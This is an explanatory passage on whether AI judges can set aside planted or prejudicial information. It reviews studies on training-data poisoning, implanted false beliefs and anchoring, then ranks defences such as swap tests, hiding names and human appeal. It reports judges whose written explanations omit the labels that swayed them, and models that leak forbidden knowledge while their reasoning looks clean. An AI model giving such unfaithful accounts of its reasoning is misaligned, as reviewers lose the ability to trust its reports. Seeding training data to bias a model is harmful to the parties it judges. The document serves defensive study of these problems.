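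Seeding leaves associations that a model learned in training, but most tests of such instructions on AI judges have used text in the prompt.

### Ignoring something in the prompt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can ignore an earlier score. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Others also included, as background, a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number and its previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

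Across 185,271 valid evaluations, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they were given the background. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, but two of the seven models' averages fell by less than 0.1 points. The design can't separate the effect of the old score from that of the other background details.

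The researchers then tried adding a warning for GPT-4.1 in one of the summarising tasks. The warning told the model to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They also tried asking the model for a step-by-step analysis.

| Added instruction | Average score without background | With background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
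| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning raised scores both with and without the background, so the gap between the two stayed about the same. An operator who looked only at the scores with the background would see a rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and might conclude that the warning had removed half the bias. The warning did usefully stop lower old scores from pulling the new score down further than higher ones did.

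The warning worked better on a company's real data, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages by whether they complied with the rules. On 219 messages, showing the model a wrong earlier label without the warning reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the label, though the label's true effect could be about five points in either direction. On another 222 messages, which an older system had labelled wrongly, the model corrected 21.6% when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. With the warning, it corrected 29.7% and 22.5%, so the old label still had some influence.

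A warning may work better if it gives the judge a reason to doubt the information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) had four judges check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. In some prompts they also saw a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the register's entries, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

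The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught. It also shows how often, out of 48 chances, each judge raised a false alarm by saying a standard had been replaced when a newer one had only updated it.

| Judge | Caught: no register | Caught: register | Caught: register and warning | False alarms: no register | False alarms: register | False alarms: register and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
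| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The faulty register made all the judges miss errors they could find from the documents alone. When warned that the register was incomplete, three judges caught most of these errors again, although Claude had missed too few for its improvement to be statistically significant. Presenting the line as an unverified note from an automated tool also helped those three. Gemma mostly kept following the register.

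The false alarms returned along with the correct catches, because the register's information was correct for the standards that were only updated. Some jurors overcorrect when a judge tells them to ignore evidence, but the models' false alarms returned only to about the level they had without the register. The models seem to have stopped relying on it altogether instead of weighing it against the documents. This is a drawback for someone checking citations, who loses the register's correct information too, although a court wants jurors to disregard evidence completely after a curative instruction.

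Kassin and Sommers's mock jurors were much better at ignoring a recording when they had reason to think it was unreliable. The two warnings differ in a similar way. Kapetanovic and colleagues warned only that the background must not count, while Shah and colleagues gave a specific reason to distrust the register and let the judges see the contrary evidence. The tasks and most of the models also differed, so giving a reason may not explain the whole contrast.

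### Challenging an implanted belief

An instruction can point to text in the prompt more easily than to something a model learned in training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false claims in language models and tried several ways of getting the models to abandon them. Some claims were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

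For each claim, the researchers had another model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and gave a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that had already been through post-training, further training on the mixture. They then measured three things that they thought would distinguish a belief from mere repetition:

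- **Use in other tasks.** One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, not the usual 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the claim.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it might be wrong, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue with it.
- **Internal activity.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then checked how it classified the implanted claim.

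The plausible claims did well on all three. The models used them in related tasks, and the probe usually classified them as true. A stricter probe could identify most of the implanted claims, but not the most plausible ones. The egregious claims were less robust. A model might use the false law of gravity to solve a physics problem, then recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

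The prompt closest to a curative instruction began, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked the model to answer from common sense and first principles. It only slightly lowered the model's belief in the false claims it had been trained on. The same challenge lowered belief substantially when the researchers had put the claims in a prompt instead.

Arguing with the models was not much more effective. Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions, but the trained models kept most of the beliefs and often tried to convince Claude that it was wrong. More time to reason also made little difference. In tests with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, at most about 10% of answers changed sides during the reasoning.

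One difficulty is that the instruction did not say which belief was false, and a model may not be able to tell. When Slocum and colleagues asked models to name the false information in their recent training, some could, but they named the same information about as often when asked for true information. The topic was prominent in their training, but they had not recognised it as false. An AI judge would have an easier task, because its prompt could name the contractor.

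Every training document began with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and some notices also listed the false parts. The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones, even though the models could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. It also made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. An accusation that a contractor abandons jobs is plausible, so a disclaimer on the original web page might do little to protect the contractor.

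Jurors, by contrast, can discount publicity when they have reason to suspect the motives behind it. A warning about reliability also helped three of Shah and colleagues' judges when it was in the prompt. Warnings in the training documents mostly failed, unless the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend the claim was true. A model trained that way did not later state the claim as fact in ordinary conversation.

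The experiment used far more text than ordinary web seeding would supply. Its 40,000 documents, at about 500 tokens each, came to 20 million tokens, or roughly 15,000 thousand-word articles about a single claim. They made up half the documents in the last round of training, and no post-training followed to weaken the effect. The model usually came to believe the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A building firm that publishes 30 articles would supply about 39,000 tokens, scattered among trillions of others. The experiment shows how persistent a strongly implanted belief can be, but the faint association left by a few articles may be much easier to override.

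### Setting knowledge aside without rejecting it

A court asks jurors to decide as if they had not read the newspapers, even if they still believe what they read. Slocum and colleagues instead asked their models to find a false belief and reject it. A closer comparison comes from forecasting research, where researchers sometimes test a model on past events by telling it to ignore everything it learned after a certain date.

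Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether nine models could disregard what they had learned, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 became known after the latest. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If they obeyed, they should have done no better on the first group, whose answers they had probably learned, than on the second. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the two groups.

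The second group of questions might have been harder, so the team compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered those months and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek's average error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have known about, so its advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

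Suppose the instruction removes 48% of a planted opinion's effect on the log odds. (The study measured forecasting error, so this is only an illustration.) The seeded judge's prior odds for the contractor rise from 2:3 to about 0.81:1. If the record favours the contractor by 1.5:1, the judge puts the chance that the contractor is in the right at 55%, compared with 50% without the instruction and 60% for a neutral judge. The contractor would narrowly win this case but lose some closer ones that a neutral judge would decide in its favour.

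The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, a local contractor's reputation may be easier to set aside than a famous company's.

Success also depends on whether the question asks for the forbidden knowledge directly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), when the question asked for a forbidden fact, three models acted as if they didn't know it about 82.5% of the time, but only 19.2% of the time when the fact just affected the answer. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, when they took place, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic that delayed them.

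Most questions a judge decides are only indirectly about what it was told to disregard. A model told to disregard the contractor's reputation can easily decline to describe it, but the reputation can still affect the model's answer about who caused the delay in March, even if no one mentions it. An institution that tests its instruction by asking the model what it knows about the parties could therefore get a reassuring result that provides little evidence about the model's verdicts.

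Newer models that reason before answering may be better at this, but the evidence conflicts. On the indirect questions in the same study, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded over 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, compared with 12% to 20% for two models that don't reason first. In the forecasting study, however, models trained to reason leaked more. Their average gap between the two groups of questions was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models. The results may conflict because the tasks differ. Working out that the Olympics should have been in 2020 takes a deliberate step, which reasoning can supply, but a forecast can improve slightly just because an outcome seems likely to the model.

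### How models compare with jurors

Some jurors disobey because they think it would be wrong to ignore strong evidence of guilt. A model may similarly disobey if its training rewarded correct answers. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that this reward explains why the reasoning models leaked more. A model that has learned that a contractor is unreliable may predict more accurately if it uses that opinion.

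Trying not to think about something can also bring it to mind, as it did for the students told not to think of a white bear. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found what may be a similar effect in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* They tested three models on indirect questions like the Olympics one, using a plain instruction alone and with each of two additions. One addition asked the model to state its restriction in a sentence before answering, and the other asked it to think step by step. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that fitted the restriction.

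| Model | Plain instruction | States the restriction first | Thinks step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 64.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 53.2% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 68.4% | 61.2% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning leads a model to recall later events, which then affect its answer. A judge that writes a long analysis before its verdict could likewise recall a contractor's reputation, which could then affect the verdict.

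Restating the restriction resembles asking jurors to commit to ignoring evidence, one of the four methods that worked best together in the 2025 juror experiments. It requires only one extra sentence from an AI judge, so it is worth trying. But the best combination of prompts in the study still failed on about 30% to 40% of the indirect questions.

Jurors and models differ more in how well they can identify where information came from. A model may have no source for what it learned in training, but it can usually identify the source of a claim in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a marked part of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model's answers agreed with a false fact, they almost always attributed it to the prompt. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words also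 showed terms such as "false" and "wrong" more strongly than usual.

Copies of the model trained on 10,000 documents about a false fact stated it as their own knowledge, without this internal sign of doubt. They also held on to it better when a user challenged the answer twice. This helps explain why an instruction to disregard information works better when the information is in the prompt than when the model learned it in training. A judge can set aside "the article above" because it can tell which information came from the article. After training, it has only an impression of the contractor, which it may be unable to distinguish from anything else it has learned.

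### What a judge's stated reasons leave out

Experiments with labels in the prompt suggest that the reasons a judge gives for its decision would not reliably reveal that the instruction had failed. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and to explain each choice briefly. Each answer had a label giving its supposed source or date. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

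With the factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answers 42% of the time. It also preferred answers attributed to an expert over those from an unknown source. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations, which instead described qualities such as clarity and completeness.

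A judge can reasonably consider an explanation's date, since one from 1950 may be outdated. But a candid judge that did so would have mentioned the date. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, so a longer one might have revealed more.

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. When two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, judged factual answers, they mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

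Models can also mention a label that had little effect on their choice. The same two models mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their explanations of factual choices, but swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed those choices. An auditor who searched a judge's explanations for suspicious words would have missed most of the influential labels and flagged some harmless ones.

Most of these judges are now old models, and the labels were in the prompt, where the models could at least have pointed to them. The forecasting study found a similar problem with knowledge learned in training. When models were told to ignore later events, over 98% of their written reasoning was free of forbidden information, but that information still improved their forecasts. This leakage was greatest in the reasoning models, whose explanations revealed the least of it.

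Jurors' accounts of their own bias can be unreliable too, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Irvin v. Dowd*. With an AI judge, the written explanation may be all that a reviewer sees. A human arbitrator checking a draft award that went against the contractor would find a discussion of the site diary and the unpaid invoices. The draft might not mention the contractor's reputation, even if that reputation had determined which account of the delay the model accepted.

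## Defences that do not depend on the judge's self-control

An instruction to disregard a contractor's reputation works only if the model can follow it. Courts also have remedies that rely less on jurors' self-control, such as moving a trial to a place where few people have read the coverage. Most of these remedies have a counterpart for AI judges.

| Court remedy | Nearest defence for an AI judge |
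|---|---|
| Limiting what lawyers and police tell the press | Keeping planted text out of training data |
| Change of venue | Using a model trained before the dispute, or one that can't recognise the parties |
| Continuance | Waiting for a newer model |
| Voir dire | Questioning the model about the parties; swap tests |
| A jury whose members read different coverage | A panel of different models |
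| A defence lawyer | A second model that argues for one side |
| Judicial training | Training the model to ignore misleading cues |
| The right to answer evidence, and appeal | Disclosure, rebuttal and human review |

None of the studies of these defences planted text about a party in a model's training data and then checked whether the defence protected that party. The evidence comes from related problems, such as bias in hiring.

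### Cleaning the training data

DFRLab proposes auditing Common Crawl and similar archives so that developers can remove harmful material before training on it. Its search for Russian and Chinese propaganda shows that such an audit is possible, but DFRLab did not train a model without the pages it found, so the benefit of removing them is unknown. The search also depended on a public dashboard that tracks the Pravda network's output, and nobody maintains a similar dashboard for a building firm.

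*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests three other changes, none of which Graf and colleagues tested:

- Software that extracts text from web pages could separate comments from articles, then drop the comments or filter them by their own quality and age.
- Filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- Developers could compare snapshots of the same page from successive crawls and flag those with new comments.

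Dropping all comments would stop planted ones from passing the filters with the article above them, but it would also discard customers' honest complaints and praise, which may be much of what the web contains about a small contractor. Comparing snapshots would probably flag many harmless pages, since people keep adding comments to popular articles.

Defences may be easier to add in website software. WordPress ran 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so a change to its default settings, such as requiring an account to comment or limiting how fast one visitor can post, could protect many sites at once.

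These measures would do little about an article on the building firm's own website. If developers recorded where each document came from, someone could discover that one publisher had written most of the text about the firm. But a developer filtering billions of pages has no reason to check the sources on one local firm.

A more drastic approach is to remove names from the training text. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. A placeholder stays the same within a document but changes between documents, so the model can learn how language and arguments work without accumulating facts about anyone. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the names had been replaced. On one set of factual questions, a normal model with 1.7 billion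 parameters answered 33.8% correctly from memory, and its counterpart answered 3.7%. When the researchers supplied the relevant text, the model trained without names did better, answering 45.6% correctly compared with the normal model's 38.9%.

This is the closest equivalent to a jury that has never heard of the defendant. However, the software missed 10% to 13% of names, and it was more likely to miss rare ones. Cohen and colleagues think this matters little because rare names account for little of a model's knowledge, but a local roofing contractor's name is rare, so the software could miss it. The person preparing the record could still replace the name by hand, which would keep the judge from connecting the case to anything it had learned under that name. The bigger problem is that somebody would have to train a capable judge from scratch, and the largest model in the study had only about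 3 billion parameters. Such a judge would probably also know little about named statutes and earlier cases, so the record would have to include them.

### Choosing a model that predates the dispute

An institution can get some of the same protection without training a model by choosing one whose training data ends before the dispute began. An article published later can't have affected that model's weights. The Llama model that DFRLab tested, for example, predates most of the Pravda network's pages.

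However, an early training cutoff does not protect against text published before it. A building firm that expects a dispute can publish its accusation before the dispute begins. The cutoff would then be like the change of venue in *Irvin v. Dowd*, which moved the trial to a county with the same newspapers.

A safer cutoff is the date of the contract, because the firm had little reason to attack this particular contractor before then. The parties could name an existing model in the contract. This would not help if another rival had smeared the contractor years earlier.

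The main drawback is reduced capability. A large building project can take years, so the model might be several generations out of date by the hearing, and older models were often more easily swayed in the bias tests described earlier. The developer may also have withdrawn the model, which would make it unavailable unless its weights were public and somebody kept a copy. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related solution from finance research, which is to use models trained only on text from before the date of the document being analysed. With either kind of model, an institution should switch off web search and confirm that post-training didn't use later text.

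Postponing the hearing is less useful for an AI judge than for a jury, because the article's influence on a trained model doesn't fade while the parties wait. If the institution switches to a newer model in the meantime, crawlers will have had longer to collect the article and any copies of it, as they did with the Pravda network's pages. But the newer model may also have been trained on the contractor's reply, or its developer may have better filters, so waiting doesn't always make things worse. Even taking the article down may not help, because developers can still use older crawls.

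### Questioning the judge and swapping names

The simplest version of voir dire is to ask the model what it knows about the parties. If it answers that the contractor abandons jobs, the institution should use another model. If it claims to know nothing, that is little evidence that it is unbiased. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which models passed direct tests of fairness but showed bias in indirect tests or in their decisions.

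A swap test examines the decisions themselves. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) illustrates the design with résumés that are identical except for a line such as "Allen Kelly (He/him)" or "Allison Kelly (She/her)". For a dispute, the tester would replace a party's name throughout the record and change nothing else.

Suppose a model judges one dispute 100 times under each name, with settings that allow its answers to vary. The party wins 62 times under its own name and 50 times under a neutral one. The standard error of the 12-point gap is

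√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.070

or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, from −2 to 26 points. If the name made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 9% of the time. The test is therefore suggestive but inconclusive. The tester would need about 270 runs under each name for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

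More runs on the same record show only how the model treats that record. To learn how the name affects decisions in general, the tester should have the model judge many disputes, each under both names. The uncertainty then depends on how many verdicts change. If 20 of 100 verdicts change, 16 in favour of the party's own name and 4 against, the gap is again 12 points, but the interval runs from about 4 to 20. If 60 change, 36 in favour and 24 against, the gap is still 12 points, but the interval runs from −3 to 27.

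Judging ten disputes ten times each provides less evidence than judging 100 different disputes once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures the effect of ignoring a similar difference. Ten AI judges, made by giving each of five models two different prompts, voted on sets of 100 pairs of answers. When the researchers treated the 1,000 votes on each set as independent, 79% of the sets in one category gave a statistically significant result, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

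Even a large, precisely measured gap would not show that seeding caused it. In this example, the party's own name helps it, which could be due to planted praise, years of honest reviews, or the name sounding like an old family business. The neutral name may also have its own effect, since a dispute involving "Contractor A" looks like a textbook exercise. Using several ordinary invented names would reduce this problem. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) takes replacements from other texts instead of using placeholders.

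If the model compares two parties or candidates, it may also prefer whichever comes first. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that audits can mistake such a preference for genuine bias. Tan and colleagues dealt with this by running every comparison in both orders.

If a party's name reliably changes an AI judge's verdict, an institution has enough reason to hide the name, even if it doesn't know the cause. To show that planted text caused the change, an investigator would need a similar model trained without that text for comparison. An earlier version of the same model that doesn't show the change would be weaker evidence, because versions differ in many ways.

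### Hiding names

Hiding a contractor's name prevents the model from applying what it has learned about that contractor, unless the remaining facts reveal the name. This takes little effort and works the same way whether the contractor's reputation is planted, honest or mistaken.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify people from interviews that left out their names. It used 822 invented interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. Without web search, three open models identified 15% to 28% of the people from memory. The researchers then took a sample of interviews in which models could identify the person and masked the remaining names, such as those of organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews.

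The second figure is a poor guide to how an AI judge would behave. It counts an interview as a success if any of several models identified the person, and the researchers had told the models to try. The figures for memory alone are closer to the case of a judge confined to the record, though these people had published much more about themselves than most roofers. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes a test on court decisions in which researchers found a low risk that language models would identify people in well-anonymised Swiss cases, but expected the risk to grow.

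The judge could recognise the contractor most easily if the planted article described the same dispute as the record. An article claiming that a roofer left a particular school's roof half finished in March could match the record without any name. A general accusation of abandoning jobs would be much harder to connect to one unnamed contractor.

Tan and colleagues took 100 invented résumés without names and added languages, hobbies and activities associated with different ethnic groups and genders in Singapore. The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, and tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Removing the languages took away most of the information about ethnicity. These results are more worrying for ordinary discrimination than for a smear against one applicant, because recognising an individual is harder than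 inferring their ethnicity or gender.

When the facts reveal who someone is, an operator with access to a model's internal workings can also try to remove the bias there. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added colleges associated with Black or white students to anonymous résumés. Removing race-related patterns from the models' internal activity significantly reduced the resulting bias. The researchers could find those patterns because they knew which bias they were looking for, but nobody has identified such a pattern for a local contractor's reputation.

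Hiding names can also remove useful information. Wu and colleagues asked a model to predict credit downgrades from companies' conference calls. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the outcomes, but it still did worse when the transcripts were anonymised. About 40% of the loss came from the model relying on different passages, and the rest from interpreting the same passages differently. A layoff, for example, may mean something different at a failing shop chain than at a profitable technology company.

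Some of this loss is intended in a dispute, because the judge should not use outside knowledge of the parties. But one of the team's methods also masked numbers and dates, and keeping these recovered more of the lost information than keeping most other details. Anyone preparing a record should therefore hide the parties' names but keep sums, dates and measurements.

### Panels of models

Several models voting together might seem to offer the protection of a mixed jury, where some members have read coverage that others have not. This works only if their errors are different. The usual measure is the effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

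*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When judges' errors are independent, their correlation *r* is 0 and nine judges count as nine. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families as they decided how one sentence related to another. It was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one set of questions and lost by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

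Better models may be less independent as judges. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, but the three leading models were still more accurate than the larger mixed panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

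Shared training data is probably part of the explanation. If several developers use the same crawl, an article that misleads one model can mislead the others. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four companies' models about 300 writing systems and found that they erred in nearly the same directions, which it attributes to their shared web text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, but it lists similar post-training and designs as other possible causes. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause either.

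A unanimous finding against the contractor therefore provides little reassurance. Disagreement is more informative, especially if the institution chooses models whose training data ends at different dates. If only the models trained after the article appeared find against the contractor, the institution should investigate.

### An opposing advocate

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a system in which an AI defence lawyer argues before an AI judge. Written criminal judgments usually describe the facts as the prosecution sees them, and models that read these descriptions tend to convict. The same model plays both judge and lawyer. The judge decides whether the act was a crime, the lawyer argues for the defendant, and the judge decides again. If the judge still finds a crime, they repeat the process to decide whether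 the act was justified and whether the defendant was responsible for it. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

The table shows results on a set of 3,412 real South Korean judgments. The version without a lawyer used the same structured questions.

| Model | Innocent found guilty: no lawyer | Innocent found guilty: lawyer | Guilty acquitted: no lawyer | Guilty acquitted: lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
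| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% | 29.9% | 1.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 19.1% |

For two models, the lawyer prevented most wrongful convictions but caused many more wrongful acquittals. For Llama, it increased wrongful convictions and reduced wrongful acquittals. On the same data, the lawyer barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's rate of wrongful convictions (from 59.7% to 58.5%) and reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 76.8% to 62.0%.

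Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the judge's threshold for conviction, not as an aid to better reasoning. A counterweight suits criminal law, which treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. It is harder to justify one in a dispute between two firms, where nobody knows in advance which side the judge favours. An advocate for the contractor alone could replace one bias with another, so a fair system would need an advocate for each side.

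The role seems to matter. In another test with Qwen, replacing the lawyer with a general critic raised wrongful convictions from 23.2% to 56.4%. A model told to argue for the contractor might point out that the site diary supports an innocent explanation for the delay. But it would share any opinion the judge had learned, because both roles use the same model. The experiment also put the slant in the text the judge read, where a lawyer could see it and respond. The parties' own lawyers already answer what is in the record, so an AI advocate adds most when a party has no lawyer. Using one also takes more computing than producing a single verdict.

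### Training and correcting the judge

Developers can also train a judge to resist misleading cues. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to training questions with two possible answers. The claim supported the right answer only half the time, so following it gave the model no advantage. They rewarded the model for correct answers and penalised it for following a claim to a wrong one.

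Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy against false majority claims from 70.1% to 83.3%. A prompt telling the untrained model to resist bias lowered accuracy to 64.9%. The training also helped with irrelevant distractions, which it had not included, and slightly with false claims of expert authority. The trained model still tended to choose whichever answer came first.

The training data needed a balance of true and false claims, because a model trained only on false claims learned to reject what the majority said even when the majority was right. In a sample of 50 answers, models trained to imitate examples of good reasoning declared their independence 89% of the time but checked the facts only 12% of the time. An institution that read the explanations might overestimate how well this training had worked.

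These cues were in the prompt, so the study doesn't show that training can neutralise a reputation already in the weights. A developer could try the same method with names by training a judge on many disputes in which each name is equally likely to belong to the winner. The judge might learn not to rely on names, because they wouldn't help it reach the right verdict. Nobody appears to have tested this against planted text.

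An alternative that needs fewer resources is to correct the judge's scores afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) compares a judge's confidence with people's choices and adjusts that confidence for groups of cases where the two differ. If a judge gives one brand a 70% chance of being preferred and people prefer it 55% of the time, the method lowers the judge's confidence for that brand. It works best when the operator can specify the bias in advance, and it needs many human choices. There may be thousands of these for a large brand, but a contractor may appear in only one dispute. If the planted text has also influenced the people making the choices, the correction will preserve its effect.

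### Disclosure, rebuttal and human appeal

A party must learn about outside knowledge before it can respond to it. Before the hearing, an institution could tell both sides which model it will use, the model's training cutoff, the model's output about them, and the results of any swap tests. The contractor could then rebut an accusation from the web as if it were in the record.

Disclosure is limited because a model can't reliably report what influenced it, so the contractor may never see the association that needs rebutting. It works better for retrieval, as long as it covers the search log as well as the answer. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect people's privacy, the model had already found the name in its searches in 37% of the responses that withheld it.

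An appeal to a human arbitrator can correct the bias even if nobody has found it. The arbitrator has probably never read the building firm's article, so the appeal brings in an unexposed judge, as a successful change of venue does. That protection is lost if the arbitrator searches for the contractor's name online. It is also weaker if the arbitrator starts from the AI's draft or summary, which may already reflect the bias. The arbitrator should read the record and reach a provisional decision before reading the AI's draft.

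There is little evidence on how well human review works for AI judges. Jeong and Lee recommend keeping a person involved because their system still makes mistakes, but they didn't test whether people catch those mistakes. Human review also costs far more than any of the automated defences. Wistrich and colleagues found that the professional judges they tested were often swayed by information they were supposed to ignore, so a human reviewer helps mainly because they have not seen the planted article.

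### Ranking the defences

The best defence depends on how much a decision is worth, how often the same party comes up, and whether the party's identity is legitimately relevant. The evidence is indirect, so this ranking is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Disputes | Candidates | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model older than the contract | Hidden names | Swap tests |
| 2 | Hidden names | Human review of rejections | Hidden brands |
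| 3 | Human appeal | Swap tests | Correction using human choices |
| 4 | Swap tests | Disclosure and rebuttal | Cleaner training data |
| 5 | Disclosure and rebuttal | Training against cues | Training against cues |
| 6 | Advocates for both sides | Panel of models | Panel of models |
| 7 | Panel of models | – | – |

Disputes, unlike the other two, have a useful cutoff date, because the parties had little reason to attack each other before the date of the contract. Using a model trained before then excludes everything published later, and hiding the parties' names weakens the effect of anything published earlier. Both measures cost little, so an institution should use them together. Building disputes also often involve enough money to justify paying for an appeal to a human.

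Job applicants have no such date, since a former employer or partner may have held a grudge for years. Hiding names is the first defence here because a recruiter rarely needs an applicant's name to assess their work. Swap tests are less useful for protecting an individual, because a test averaged over thousands of applicants could easily miss a smear against one of them. A recruiter could run the test on each rejected application, but hiding the name would be simpler. Having people review every rejection would be expensive, so an employer might limit review to applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist, where a small bias matters most.

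A shopping assistant needs current information, which rules out an old model, and a product recommendation is too minor to justify an appeal. But the same brands come up often, so an operator can run thousands of swap tests and detect even a small preference. Hiding brands while the model compares specifications would remove that preference, but also legitimate knowledge about reliability and repairs. The operator could add that knowledge back as data, such as warranty terms and return rates. Cleaning the training data ranks higher here than for a local contractor because a large brand has the money to look for planted text and enough influence to get a developer's attention.
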